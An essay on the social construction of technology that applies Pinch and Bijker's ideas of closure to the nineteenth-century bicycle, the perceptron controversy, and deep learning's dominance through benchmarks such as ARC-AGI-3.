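# Closure and Stabilization in the Social Construction of Technology, Applied to AI Paradigms and Definitions of AI Safety

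## How Pinch and Bijker explain the end of a technological controversy

The social construction of technology (SCOT) is a sociological approach that explains the form of a technology by the meanings social groups give it. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker (1984) set it out in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, with the nineteenth-century bicycle as their main example. An argument over a technology can end because somebody solves the problem. Pinch and Bijker pointed out that it can also end because the people involved come to believe that somebody has solved it, or because they take up a different problem and lose interest in the old one.

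The same thing could happen in artificial intelligence. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data, now dominates the field. Its long-standing rival, symbolic AI, represents knowledge as explicit symbols and rules. The two camps were already at odds in the 1960s, during the perceptron controversy over an early kind of neural network. The field's vocabulary is settling too. AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from causing harm, though groups disagree about which harms the term covers. Alignment means making AI systems act as intended or in line with human values, which leaves open whose intentions and which values. SCOT offers a way to ask whether the approach or the vocabulary has settled too early, but one of its founding principles keeps it from supplying a standard for answering.

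### One bicycle, several machines

In the 1870s the standard bicycle was the "Ordinary", later known as the penny-farthing, whose rider sat high above a very large front wheel. A SCOT analysis starts by identifying the relevant social groups, each a set of people who share one meaning of a technology and so see the same problems in it. For the Ordinary, *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* lists producers, young athletic riders, women cyclists and anti-cyclists. Women saw it as the "Unsafe machine" because it caught their skirts and threw them. Young men "of means and nerve" used the same bicycle, their "Macho machine", to impress women, and a safer version would presumably have been less impressive.

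Pinch and Bijker use the term "interpretive flexibility" (spelled "interpretative" in their paper) for this state, in which different groups understand the same technology differently. Bijker (1990), in *Do not despair*, treats the single object of metal, wood and rubber as several artefacts, one for each meaning. Designers who work on the women's problem will build a different bicycle from designers who work on the racers' problem, so the machine itself does not determine how it develops.

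Pinch and Bijker adapted the three steps of their 1984 programme from the sociology of science. The researcher first shows that a technology was open to several interpretations, then shows how that openness ended, and finally relates the outcome to the wider society. Pinch and Bijker left the last step largely undone. They suggested that a group's social and political situation shapes its values, which in turn shape the meaning it gives an artefact, but they conceded that sociologists had not yet carried out this step even for science.

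### How a dispute closes

For Pinch and Bijker, closure is the end of a controversy, when the relevant groups no longer see an open problem. Because closure depends on how the groups see the problem, it can happen even if nobody has solved the problem in the ordinary sense. Pinch and Bijker described two mechanisms of closure and assumed there were others.

In rhetorical closure, someone persuades a group that a problem is solved, whether or not it is. In the bicycle example, advertisers of a model called the "Facile" asked cyclists why they risked their lives on "high Machines" when a 40-inch or 42-inch Facile gave the same advantages with "almost absolute safety". Pinch and Bijker count this as a rhetorical move because engineers of the time knew that the Facile's height and the rider's forward position made it dangerous.

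The advertisement is weaker evidence of rhetorical closure than it appears. It contrasts the Facile with high machines, and Ritchie, in *Bicycle Racing and Recreation*, groups the Facile with the "Kangaroo" under alternative designs. The makers seem to have changed the bicycle and then exaggerated what the change achieved, which differs from declaring a problem solved without changing the design. Pinch and Bijker also present the advertisement only as an attempt at closure and give no sign that any cyclist believed it.

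Their example from physics is better. In 1967 a controversy began over a claim by Robert Dicke, a Princeton physicist, that he had observed the Sun to be wider at its equator than from pole to pole. Such a bulge might account for part of an anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Physicists regarded the explanation of that anomaly as one of the great successes of Einstein's general relativity, so Dicke's claim made rival theories of gravity more credible. By 1974 critics had published eighteen major theoretical papers against Dicke. Then Henry Hill made a new measurement that contradicted Dicke's. The scientific press covered it widely, and from then on people cited Hill whenever the question came up again. Nobody explored the possible loopholes in Hill's experiment, although scientists did explore them in his other work, on solar oscillations. His result also carried more weight with physicists at large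 than with the "core set", the few specialists closest to the dispute. Hill may still have been right, since a rhetorical closure can reach a true conclusion.

In closure by redefinition, a technology comes to count as the solution to a different problem. Dunlop and the other champions of the air-filled tyre offered it as a cure for vibration. Three groups opposed it. Most engineers thought it a theoretical and practical monstrosity. The general public found it ugly, and Pinch and Bijker quote an account of messenger boys who "guffawed at the sausage tyre". Sporting cyclists on high-wheelers saw no need for it because they did not regard vibration as a problem.

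Then somebody fitted the air tyre to a racing bicycle. The crowd at the track laughed until the bicycle outpaced every rival. Handicappers soon had to give high-wheel riders a considerable start against low-wheelers on air tyres, and before long no serious racer would compete on anything else. In 1890 R. J. Mecredy, riding on air tyres, won all the British championships for safety bicycles, the newer low-wheeled kind. Sporting cyclists and the general public had now accepted the tyre as a way to go as fast as possible, though neither group had changed its mind about vibration.

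Pinch and Bijker insist that this was not logically necessary. A cyclist could have replied that speed is not the most important quality of a bicycle, or that a smooth track is a poor guide to speed on ordinary roads, just as a Formula One car's performance is a poor guide to which saloon a family should buy. The race's authority as a test depended on people agreeing that it tested the right thing. AI researchers use a close counterpart, the benchmark, which is a shared test with a numerical score. Still, the tyre did win. People could choose whether to judge tyres by racing, but once they had, the result depended a good deal on the tyre's physical properties.

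Winning races did not answer every complaint about the air tyre. UMSL's *The Social Construction of Technology*, a university teaching guide, also lists the objection that it slipped sideways and compromised safety. Pinch and Bijker decline to explain how the engineers came to accept the tyre, calling it "another story". This is a real gap, since the engineers were the group with technical objections.

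### Closure and stabilization

The term "closure" suggests a sudden change from an open dispute to a settled one. Bijker worried that this made SCOT too static, and used a second concept, stabilization, for the gradual process by which one form or meaning comes to be taken for granted. An artefact is more stable for a group when the meanings that group gives it are more uniform, and its stability can fall as well as rise.

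Bijker describes the invention of the safety bicycle as a process that lasted eighteen years, from 1879 to 1897, rather than an event in 1884, one of the usual dates. He traced this process through the writing of the period by looking for when authors dropped their "modalities", the qualifying phrases people use for things they still regard as new or doubtful. *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, by Rosen, describes how by the end everyone took low wheels, a rear chain drive, a diamond frame and air tyres for granted. A historian can look for the same loss of qualifiers in any body of text.

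Bijker calls closure almost irreversible, and he thinks that people rewrite the history of a dispute as soon as they agree. A cyclist with a puncture today may wish for a better air tyre but will hardly think of going back to solid ones. Some closed disputes do reopen, however. In the 1890s people could see the car as the clean alternative to the horse, but by the 1960s new groups with new concerns had come to the opposite view. SCOT scholars have since written of temporary closure for such cases. Aibar (1996), in *The Evaluative Relevance of Social Studies of Technology*, goes further and holds that closure is never definitive, since people can reopen any settled technology if they put in enough work. But if nobody is willing to do that work, the dispute is closed for most practical purposes.

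### The symmetry principle

Pinch and Bijker's explanation rests on the symmetry principle, which they took from the sociologist David Bloor. Bloor asked sociologists of science to look for the same kinds of cause when explaining true and false beliefs. Physicists came to accept X-rays and to reject N-rays, a supposed radiation that turned out not to exist. A sociologist following Bloor's principle would not explain belief in X-rays by the facts and belief in N-rays by wishful thinking or ambition.

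Pinch and Bijker applied the rule to machines. A historian may not explain the success of the safety bicycle by saying that it worked, or the failure of the Ordinary by saying that it did not. The Ordinary worked very well for the young men who rode it. In Bijker's formulation, a machine works because relevant groups accept it, so the historian also has to explain why it works.

This is hard to believe as a statement about the world, and the air tyre is an awkward case for it because the tyre's speed plainly helped persuade the racers. It makes more sense as a rule of method, because it stops a historian from reading the winner's virtues back into a period when nobody agreed on what the virtues were. Bijker and Aibar both defend it in these terms. They say their relativism is methodological, and that someone who follows the rule can still judge one technology better than another for a given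 purpose.

Calling a closure "premature" means that people stopped arguing too soon, and judging that requires a standard, either a better option that they passed over or a problem that they wrongly thought was solved. Under the symmetry principle, the analyst cannot use any such standard in the explanation. A symmetrical account will therefore describe a hasty closure and a well-founded one in identical terms, because in both cases the groups stopped seeing a problem. Hindsight is also not much help if Bijker is right that the winners rewrite the history. So anyone who calls a closure premature has to use a standard from outside SCOT and say where it came from.

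### What the critics dispute

Klein and Kleinman (2002), in *The Social Construction of Technology*, object that SCOT treats society as a collection of groups that meet as equals, with no relevant group left out. They trace part of the problem to how Bijker finds his groups. He does it by "rolling a snowball", which means interviewing a few participants, asking them who else matters, and continuing from there. This method will probably miss any group that the participants excluded or never noticed. Klein and Kleinman add that Bijker attributes closure to consensus without explaining how the consensus formed or why one group's meaning prevailed. For example, he observes that patents gave the Edison company a strong position in electric lighting, but he does not ask why some firms can defend a patent and others cannot.

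Bijker had already given a partial answer in 1990. He did not want to treat power as a ready-made cause, because its distribution was one of the things he hoped to explain. His case was the fluorescent lamp. General Electric got the lamp onto the market despite resistance from the electric utilities, but had to make a different lamp from the one originally in question, and Bijker asks which side was then more powerful. That is a fair question about two powerful groups, but it does not help much with a group that never reached the negotiation.

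*Rethinking the Social Construction of Technology through 'Following the Actors'* describes Bijker's larger response, the "technological frame", as the shared stock of goals, theories, test procedures and model artefacts that grows up within a group as a technology stabilizes. The frame then limits what the group's members can easily think or do. Where one group's frame dominates, Bijker expects conventional innovation, because that group defines both the problems and what counts as solving them. Where two entrenched groups have competing frames, arguments that persuade one group do little to persuade the other, and each may appeal to third parties. Klein and Kleinman welcome the frame as a first step towards accounting for social structure but find Bijker's treatment of power late and vague. Their criticism seems right, because a researcher who does not know who could block whom cannot tell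 whether a group was persuaded or gave up.

Another objection comes from the political theorist Langdon Winner, who charged that social constructivists study how technologies arise but neglect what the technologies then do to people, including those who had no voice in the design. He wanted to know which choices never reached the agenda, and to have a moral standpoint from which to criticise the outcome. Aibar replies that questions about consequences are still worth asking, and that concepts such as the technological frame help reveal options nobody considered. He rejects the demand for a moral standpoint because, he says, weaker groups usually know their own interests and need resources more than ethical advice. But he grants that groups are unequal, that most closures are not democratic agreements, and that his colleagues have paid too little attention to politics. The remaining disagreement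 is mostly about whether SCOT cannot address Winner's questions or its researchers have merely been slow to take them up.

Nick Clayton, editor of the Veteran-Cycle Club's journal, *The Boneshaker*, also challenged the bicycle history itself. Bijker and Pinch replied in "SCOT Answers, Other Questions". The title suggests their defence was that they and Clayton wanted to explain different things. Differences between the published versions of the history are a separate reason for caution. Klein and Kleinman note that the 1984 account focuses mainly on two groups of potential buyers, while Bijker's 1995 retelling gives manufacturers a larger role and brings in Parliament, advertising and ideas about gender. These versions are too different for both to be the full explanation. Researchers can still use the concepts to decide what to look for, even if the case that introduced them contains errors,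 but the bicycle is then weaker evidence that disputes end in this way.

### A test for premature closure

Closure is premature if it shuts out a workable alternative or leaves a group's problem unsolved. This judgment is an addition to SCOT, and the four-part test below is original to this reference.

1. A workable alternative existed at the time. Somebody had built it, or had shown enough of it to make further work reasonable.
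2. Something other than results stopped it, such as a loss of funding, or an argument that people cited well beyond what it established.
3. A group's problem stayed unsolved after the dispute ended. The group need not have taken part in the dispute.
4. Reopening the question is costly, because money, skills, equipment or rules now depend on the outcome.

There are grounds for calling closure a mistake if a workable alternative lost for reasons other than its results, or if closure left a problem unsolved. How much the mistake matters depends on how hard the controversy is to reopen, since people can soon correct one that is easy to undo.

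The test deliberately breaks the symmetry principle by treating "workable" and "results" as things an outsider can assess. One difficulty is that a test result is evidence only about the problem that was tested, so a win on the race track is no evidence about side-slip. A worse difficulty is that an alternative that lost its support early will have few results, so the evidence is likely to be poorest where closure did the most damage. A weak record should therefore count against an alternative only in proportion to the effort people put into it.

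The test gives mixed results on the 1984 examples. Closure on the air tyre was mostly not premature. Solid tyres and sprung frames were workable alternatives, but the air tyre beat the solid tyre on the track and also cured the vibration that riders had complained about. Only the side-slip complaint is unaccounted for. The Facile advertisement left a safety problem unsolved, but other makers went on designing safer bicycles, so the question was easy to reopen. Hill's measurement comes closest to premature closure, because a rival theory of gravity was available and people went on citing one experiment whose loopholes nobody had examined. Whether that closure was premature depends on what an examination would have found, and on how hard it would have been by then to get funding for a new measurement.

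## The perceptron controversy as a historical case of closure

None of the 1984 examples is a clear case of premature closure. The dispute over early neural networks is a better candidate, because artificial intelligence researchers largely abandoned the approach in the 1960s and took it up again twenty years later. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) presents that history as the closing and reopening of one controversy, and explicitly uses the terms "closure" and "interpretive flexibility".

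Olazaran's doctoral thesis from Edinburgh draws on the technical papers and press reports of the period and on interviews with 42 people, most of them conducted in the United States in the autumn of 1989. The interviewees included leading figures from both camps and two officials who had worked at the Office of Naval Research, the Navy's science funder, during the relevant years. The evidence is weaker because Frank Rosenblatt, the central figure on the losing side, had died in 1971 and could not be interviewed. The others were recalling the 1960s when neural networks were back in fashion, which probably affected what they remembered.

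His idea of closure also differs slightly from Pinch and Bijker's. He takes it from the sociologists of science Harry Collins and Bruno Latour, and in his account one side wins when its opponents can no longer gather enough money, colleagues, machines and arguments to contest its view. A controversy can close even if the losers still consider the problem open, as long as hardly anyone listens to them.

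### What the perceptron could learn

Rosenblatt, a researcher at Cornell, designed the perceptron to learn to classify patterns from examples. The first machine, the Mark 1, had a grid of 400 sensors wired to 512 "association units", which fed eight output units. An output unit added up the signals it received, each multiplied by a weight, and fired if the total passed a threshold. Only these weights could change, and the machine adjusted them whenever it gave a wrong answer. Rosenblatt showed that if some setting of the weights could do a task, this procedure would find one in a finite number of steps.

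The Navy presented the project to the press in 1958. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. Rosenblatt demonstrated a simulation on an IBM computer that could tell whether a square lay on the left or the right of a field. It was right 97 times in 100. The program grouped patterns by how much they overlapped on the grid, so it could not have told a square from a triangle of similar size in the same test. Rosenblatt admitted this limitation repeatedly in print.

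The simplest task that a single layer of adjustable weights cannot perform is "exclusive or" (XOR), which outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose an output unit receives inputs x1 and x2 directly and fires when w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b is greater than zero, where w1 and w2 are the weights and b is a bias (the threshold with its sign reversed). To compute XOR, the weights and bias must satisfy four conditions.

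| x1 | x2 | Required output | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | b ≤ 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w1 + b > 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w2 + b > 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w1 + w2 + b ≤ 0 |

Adding the two conditions for a single active input gives w1 + w2 + 2b > 0, or w1 + w2 + b > −b. Since b is zero or negative, −b is at least zero, so w1 + w2 + b must be positive. That contradicts the last row, so no choice of weights satisfies all the conditions.

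Adding one "hidden" unit between input and output removes the difficulty. The hidden unit h fires only when x1 + x2 > 1.5, that is, when both inputs are on, and the output unit fires when x1 + x2 − 2h > 0.5. With one input on, the sum is 1 and the output fires. With both on, the hidden unit subtracts 2, so the sum is 0 and the output does not fire.

All of this was known before 1969. J. K. Hawkins had used XOR to illustrate the limits of single-layer networks in a 1961 review, and had noted that networks with intermediate layers could compute any such function. But somebody had to set the weights of the hidden units by hand, as in the example above, because nobody had a dependable rule for learning them.

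### What Minsky and Papert proved

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert worked on symbolic AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They began a mathematical study of perceptrons around 1963 and published it as *Perceptrons* in 1969. Minsky told Olazaran that neural network researchers had been trying to get money for bigger machines although the work did not seem to be making progress.

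Minsky and Papert had to restrict the perceptron to develop any theory of it. In their version, each association unit takes input from only a small part of the grid, and the perceptron's "order" is the largest number of grid points that feed any one unit. They proved that computing parity (whether the number of active points is odd or even) requires at least one unit to take input from the entire grid. XOR is parity for two points. They also proved that the order needed to tell whether a figure is connected, meaning all in one piece, grows without limit as the grid grows. An ordinary serial computer could do both tasks with short programs.

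These theorems hold for perceptrons with one layer of adjustable weights and local association units. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" for networks with more adjustable layers, and they called confirming or rejecting that judgement an important research problem.

David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied to Minsky and Papert in a 1970 review. He pointed out that people cannot see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots, so failing at parity is no great defect in a model of human perception. He also objected that Minsky and Papert had mistaken a "temporary handhold" for the finished structure, since perceptron researchers were mainly interested in networks with several layers.

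Olazaran counts this as interpretive flexibility and concludes that nothing in Minsky and Papert's case was intrinsically more compelling than the reply. That conclusion is too strong for the theorems, which Block did not dispute, but fair for the judgement about multilayer networks, on which neither side had a result. Researchers nevertheless came to cite the book as showing that neural networks in general were not worth pursuing.

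### How three groups stopped

Two of the three main groups had stopped this research about three years before *Perceptrons* appeared, so the book's publication did not end their work. Minsky's arguments were already well known when they stopped, however.

Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had built a machine called the Madaline, and wanted to train networks with two adjustable layers. Widrow told Olazaran that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". Meanwhile, the learning rule that he and his student Marcian Hoff had invented for single layers worked very well in adaptive antennas, and others soon used it in telephone equipment. By about 1966 Widrow had moved to signal processing. He later dismissed *Perceptrons* as irrelevant, because his group had worked on more complicated networks than the ones in the book.

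The group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) ran into the same obstacle with its machine, Minos. Charles Rosen, one of its leaders, said that training more than one layer was the most critical problem and that they never solved it. Their money ran out in 1966. They hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, to teach them LISP, the programming language of symbolic AI, and proposed a mobile robot, later named Shakey. Rosen said it took 18 months to two years to sell the robot to the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), partly because some people there disliked perceptrons and knew the group's background.

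Rosenblatt kept working on perceptrons. Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research said that his office could give grants of about $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. Rosenblatt never got ARPA money, and he could not get a security clearance, apparently because of his involvement in a peace movement during the Korean War. Olazaran could not establish when Rosenblatt's funding was cut. Denicoff was sure that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before 1969, but at a memorial in 1971 a Cornell colleague blamed the Mansfield Amendment, a rule in the 1970 defence budget that tied research money to military needs. In his last years Rosenblatt was building a perceptron called Tobermory, which was meant to see, hear and speak.

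The perceptron controversy does not fit Pinch and Bijker's definition of closure neatly. Widrow and the SRI group took up different problems, though neither had been persuaded that multilayer networks were impossible. Their move resembles closure by redefinition, although Olazaran does not call it that. Rosenblatt still thought the question was open but lacked the means to pursue it. Only the wider field, which had not tried to train these networks, came to regard the matter as settled, and this looks like rhetorical closure.

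### The official history

Symbolic AI was growing quickly in the same years. ARPA supplied about 75 per cent of American AI funding in the decade from 1964, and most of its money went to a few centres such as MIT, Carnegie and Stanford University. The money also bought computers, which were scarce. The SRI group did not get one for simulations until 1964, late in its neural network project.

In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, Olazaran (1996) examines the field's later account of the controversy, in which Minsky and Papert's proofs showed that neural networks had to be abandoned. Olazaran argues that this interpretation resulted from the rise of symbolic AI and helped legitimize it, while researchers still had considerable room to disagree.

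The thesis contains good evidence for this. In 1963 Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman left neural networks out of *Computers and Thought*, the main collection of early AI papers, because they judged the field's progress "barely discernible". In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI, counted the absence of specific competing hypotheses as evidence for their own. That absence is weak evidence if the competitors lack money and computers, but it is not worthless, since the competitors who did have money had also failed to train a second layer.

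### How the controversy reopened

Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, worked out a method for training hidden layers in the early 1970s. He told Olazaran that he took it to Minsky in 1970 or 1971 as a way around the conclusions of *Perceptrons*, and that Minsky was not interested. Minsky, who recalled the idea unprompted, had judged it impractical because it learned slowly and such methods usually got stuck on locally optimal solutions. Werbos's thesis committee was no more enthusiastic about neural networks, and his 1974 thesis applied the method to political forecasting instead.

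The method that succeeded was back-propagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published in 1986. Rosenblatt had used a similar name in 1962 for passing errors backwards through a network, but had no adequate theory of how to do it. One obstacle was that each unit jumped from 0 to 1 at a threshold, so its output could not be used to tell whether a small change in a weight would help. Rumelhart and his colleagues replaced the jump with a smooth S-shaped curve, whose slope at output o is proportional to o(1 − o).

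During training, the network produces its outputs, and each output unit gets an error signal, δ = o(1 − o)(t − o), where o is the unit's output and t is the output it should have given. A hidden unit has no target of its own, so its error signal is o(1 − o) times the sum of the output units' error signals, each multiplied by the weight of the connection to that unit. Each weight then changes in proportion to the product of the error signal of the unit it leads to and the output of the unit it comes from.

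With this method, a small network learned four-input parity after 45,200 presentations. Rumelhart and his colleagues considered this a success and said that Minsky and Papert's pessimism had been misplaced. Minsky and Papert asked whether 45,200 was good or bad, and warned that such methods perform worse on larger problems. Their objection was much like the earlier one, but it no longer deterred researchers. By one count that Olazaran cites, the number of neural network researchers rose from 200 to 1,200 between 1986 and 1988.

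Accounts of the controversy changed as the field did. In 1981 Minsky told the *New Yorker* that *Perceptrons* had put a stop to a literature of several thousand papers. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, wrote instead that AI had appropriated the book as proof that neural networks were universally bad, when more than half of it described surprising things that perceptrons could do. According to a 1988 study for DARPA (formerly ARPA), the agency had largely abandoned neural networks after Minsky and Papert pointed out the XOR problem. However, it had never funded Rosenblatt.

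### Was it only a technical delay?

The obvious alternative to Olazaran's account is that neural networks stalled because nobody could train them and computers were too weak, and revived when both changed. His own interviews support the point about training, since Widrow, Rosen and Nils Nilsson, also of SRI, all described the failure to train them. Olazaran reports this fully but cannot give it full weight because he follows the symmetry principle, which here rules out a plausible explanation before anyone has looked at the evidence.

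The argument from computing power is weaker. Papert argued that the demonstrations of the 1980s ran on small computers and "could have been done in 1970 with ease". This seems right for XOR, which a network of four units learned in 2,232 presentations. It is doubtful for NETtalk, which had more than 18,000 connections, learned to pronounce English text and caused much of the excitement. One training run took about twelve hours on a VAX, a computer that did not exist in 1970. Better machines were probably needed to impress people, though not to show that hidden layers could learn.

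Papert admitted to "some hostility" behind the book and to a wish to stop money being wasted on neural networks. Both admissions are credible because they did not help his case. He blamed the book's reception on a culture in AI that looked for one universal mechanism and so made universal judgments. He also attributed the revival of neural networks to culture, particularly the prestige of brain science and a turn towards holistic thinking. This explanation suited him because it meant that back-propagation had refuted nothing. Deep learning's later dominance has discredited his warning that networks "scale very badly".

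The two explanations fit different years. The failure to train a second layer is a good explanation for what Widrow and the SRI group did in the mid-1960s, and it is hard to call their decisions mistaken. It does not explain why a method that existed on paper by the early 1970s attracted so little interest. Olazaran's account is better for that period, although Minsky's doubts were reasonable and Werbos had no working network to show him. On the four-part test, closure was not clearly premature in 1966, when there was no workable alternative, but it became clearly premature during the 1970s. How much time the field lost is unknown, but the upper limit is about fifteen years.

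A single case cannot show how often this happens, and this one is a biased sample because Olazaran chose it knowing that the losing side had come back. Analog computing declined in the same years, and a historian who had chosen it instead might have described a closure that was correct. The return of neural networks also does not imply that every approach now out of favour deserves another chance. The case does show that a capable research field can treat an intuition as a theorem for more than a decade. Block pointed out the gap in 1970, within a year of the book's publication, so noticing it did not require hindsight.

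## What studies of deep learning's dominance show

By the late 1980s, neural networks were again one of several approaches to AI. Since 2012 they have displaced nearly all the others. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, tried to explain how this happened. They call the dominance of ever-larger deep learning models a "monoculture", a term from farming, where planting a single crop can produce high yields while reducing variety. They do not use SCOT or Pinch and Bijker's concept of closure.

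Koch and Peterson conducted 45 in-depth interviews, studied archives including Edward Feigenbaum's papers at Stanford, and analysed 90,000 research papers. They interviewed the officials who introduced benchmarks, and both builders and critics of deep learning. Many leading figures from the early decades had died, so Koch and Peterson covered that period by interviewing people who had done their doctorates in the symbolic AI groups.

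### From rival schools to a shared score

In the first of Koch and Peterson's three periods, from 1955 to 1987, the leaders of symbolic AI could not agree on what intelligence was. Newell and Simon imitated human problem-solving, John McCarthy relied on formal logic, and Minsky expected intelligence to emerge from many simple modules. They demonstrated their ideas on toy problems, but their methods rarely worked on larger ones. Funders had no good way to choose between these approaches. One history that Koch and Peterson quote describes officials in the 1980s judging projects by the speakers' "body language, perspiration, and nervousness". Companies invested heavily in expert systems, programs that reasoned from rules people had entered by hand. These systems failed outside narrow tasks, and the funding stopped.

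The second period, from 1987 to 2011, began with speech recognition. In 1985, Allen Sears, a DARPA official, had proposed a competition. Teams would transcribe recordings they had never heard, the most accurate would win the grant, and everyone would have to share their methods. His colleague Charles Wayne ran the first contest in 1987 with two entrants. A statistical system from the company BBN narrowly beat a rule-based one from Carnegie Mellon. The next year, with five more teams, the statistical approach won decisively. Benchmarks spread to other areas, and eventually researchers could hardly publish at a major machine learning conference without a record score.

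For two decades this did not produce a monoculture. Data and computing power were scarce, so several statistical methods scored about equally well. Reviewers also considered other qualities, such as a method's simplicity and how many examples it needed to learn from.

This changed in 2012, the start of the third period, which Koch and Peterson follow to 2021. A neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet photo-labelling contest with an error rate more than ten percentage points below any rival's. Its design was nearly identical to that of a 1989 network, but its makers trained it on graphics cards, which let them increase the number of adjustable weights from about 10,000 to 60 million. Other methods could not make as much use of the cards or of ImageNet's 1.3 million labelled pictures.

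From then on, the surest way to get a higher score was to train a bigger network on more data, and technology companies had the biggest networks and the most data. Koch and Peterson estimate that the American government spent a little over $6 billion on AI research in 2022, while Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion. A scientist at Apple told them that adding data and computation was the "path of least resistance" because it guaranteed some improvement, while a real breakthrough was uncertain.

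*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, which covers the same history, describes a feedback loop. Researchers cannot easily see how a large network works, so reviewers have little besides its test score to judge it by. Deep learning's success thus made the field more dependent on the kind of test it excelled at.

### What the publication counts measure

To support the claim that variety declined, Koch and Peterson searched papers published between 1993 and 2018 at 14 leading conferences for keywords linked to five approaches. They estimated how fast researchers were publishing on each. Deep learning papers multiplied from 2013, while the numbers for the other approaches stayed roughly flat.

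Because the field was growing quickly, the other methods' share of attention shrank even though the number of papers on them stayed about the same. This is a loss of diversity, but Koch and Peterson overstate it when they write that these methods "effectively faded away". The graph compares only machine learning techniques with one another, so the evidence for the earlier defeat of rule-based systems comes from the interviews and archives. Keywords also cannot distinguish a paper that merely enlarges a network from one that combines a network with symbolic reasoning, if both use the term "deep learning". The data stop in 2018, before the current generation of language models.

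Publication counts also cannot show whether the neglected methods could have produced further results, because the counts would fall in the same way whether a field dropped a good idea or a bad one.

### Benchmarks as a race track

This history can be read as closure by redefinition, although Koch and Peterson do not make that claim. Before 1987, researchers argued about what intelligence was and whether a program explained any of it. The speech contests answered the narrower question of whose system got more words right. Linguists had dismissed BBN's kind of model as "dumb engineering". The contests did not refute this complaint, but it mattered less once accuracy decided who got grants, much as objections to the air tyre mattered less once the tyre won races. People at the time acknowledged that word accuracy was a crude measure because it ignored meaning and grammar.

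An exchange in 2017 follows the same pattern. Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht, accepting a prize at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, compared deep learning to alchemy because nobody understood why it worked. Yann LeCun, one of its pioneers, was furious but did not dispute the lack of theory. He compared rejecting more effective methods for lack of theory to searching for lost keys under a street light when you know you dropped them elsewhere. Some researchers still reject this answer, so closure is incomplete even among specialists. In *On Tables with Numbers, with Numbers*, Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis (2025) attack computational linguistics for its "growing obsession" with score tables.

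The comparison with the bicycle fails in two ways. First, cyclists took up racing on their own, whereas DARPA chose the speech test and paid the winner. Klein and Kleinman accused SCOT of neglecting this sort of power. Second, the 2012 ImageNet result was not a redefinition, because computer vision researchers had been competing on benchmarks for years and AlexNet won under rules its rivals had already accepted. Closure by redefinition is therefore a good account of how statistical methods displaced rules, but a poor account of how deep learning displaced the other statistical methods.

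### The argument from performance

The simplest explanation for deep learning's dominance is that it works. Symbolic AI had about thirty years and most of the available money, so neglect cannot explain its defeat, though it partly explains the earlier defeat of neural networks. The benchmarks also measured real ability, because systems had to perform well on recordings or pictures they had not been trained on. Deep learning later succeeded at tasks very different from those DARPA had chosen. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the problem of predicting the shapes of proteins.

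Koch and Peterson accept much of this. They think the question of whether a monoculture produces knowledge better or worse than open-ended research can't be answered. The best argument for deep learning's monoculture, they say, may be that it is bringing the field closer to its original goal of general intelligence. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* states more bluntly that benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did."

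Recent results on ARC-AGI-3 strengthen the case because François Chollet, who helped design the test, is sceptical of scaling. He had told Koch and Peterson that it was giving diminishing returns and that the field would eventually have to explore new directions. He created the first ARC puzzles in 2019 to defeat systems that rely on memorized patterns. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes the latest version, a set of unfamiliar games on a grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to work out both the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people seeing the game for the first time. Human testers could solve every game, but in March 2026 the best AI models scored below 1 per cent.

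The best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 was 7.78 per cent as of July, as Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

These scores come from the standard setup, in which a model carries forward only the notes it selects. In a second setup, which preserves the model's earlier reasoning between moves, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent and the later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already attributed much of an earlier model's poor performance to this difference. Some of deep learning's apparent weakness in the spring therefore probably came from how the foundation ran the test.

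At the end of 2025, a critic could have pointed to ARC-AGI-3 as a problem on which an alternative worked and deep learning did not. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program, entered in the benchmark's preview contest, that systematically searched each game's possible states without learning anything. It solved a median of 30 out of 52 levels and came third, far ahead of the language models. The critic's argument would have held for about nine months. The preview had only six games, so its scores are not directly comparable with later ones.

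### Do the tests favour the approach?

The usual reply to such results is that a field chooses tests its favoured approach can pass. Koch and Peterson cite earlier research, by Koch and others, which found that companies and elite universities produce most of the benchmarks in use. This objection applies less to ARC-AGI-3, whose designers wanted to expose what current systems lacked. But ARC-AGI-3 is still a game with an exact winning condition, and its score counts only moves in the game. The score leaves out how much data and electricity went into training the model, and whether anyone can explain what the model did. Those are the problems that concern Koch and Peterson, and a model could get a perfect score without reducing any of them.

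The foundation itself thinks that today's reasoning models can automate any domain if they know enough about it and can get exact feedback on whether their answers are right. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between such verifiable tasks and open-ended ones. In their first trials, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. Peer reviewers weigh several values at once, which is the kind of judgment that benchmarks displaced.

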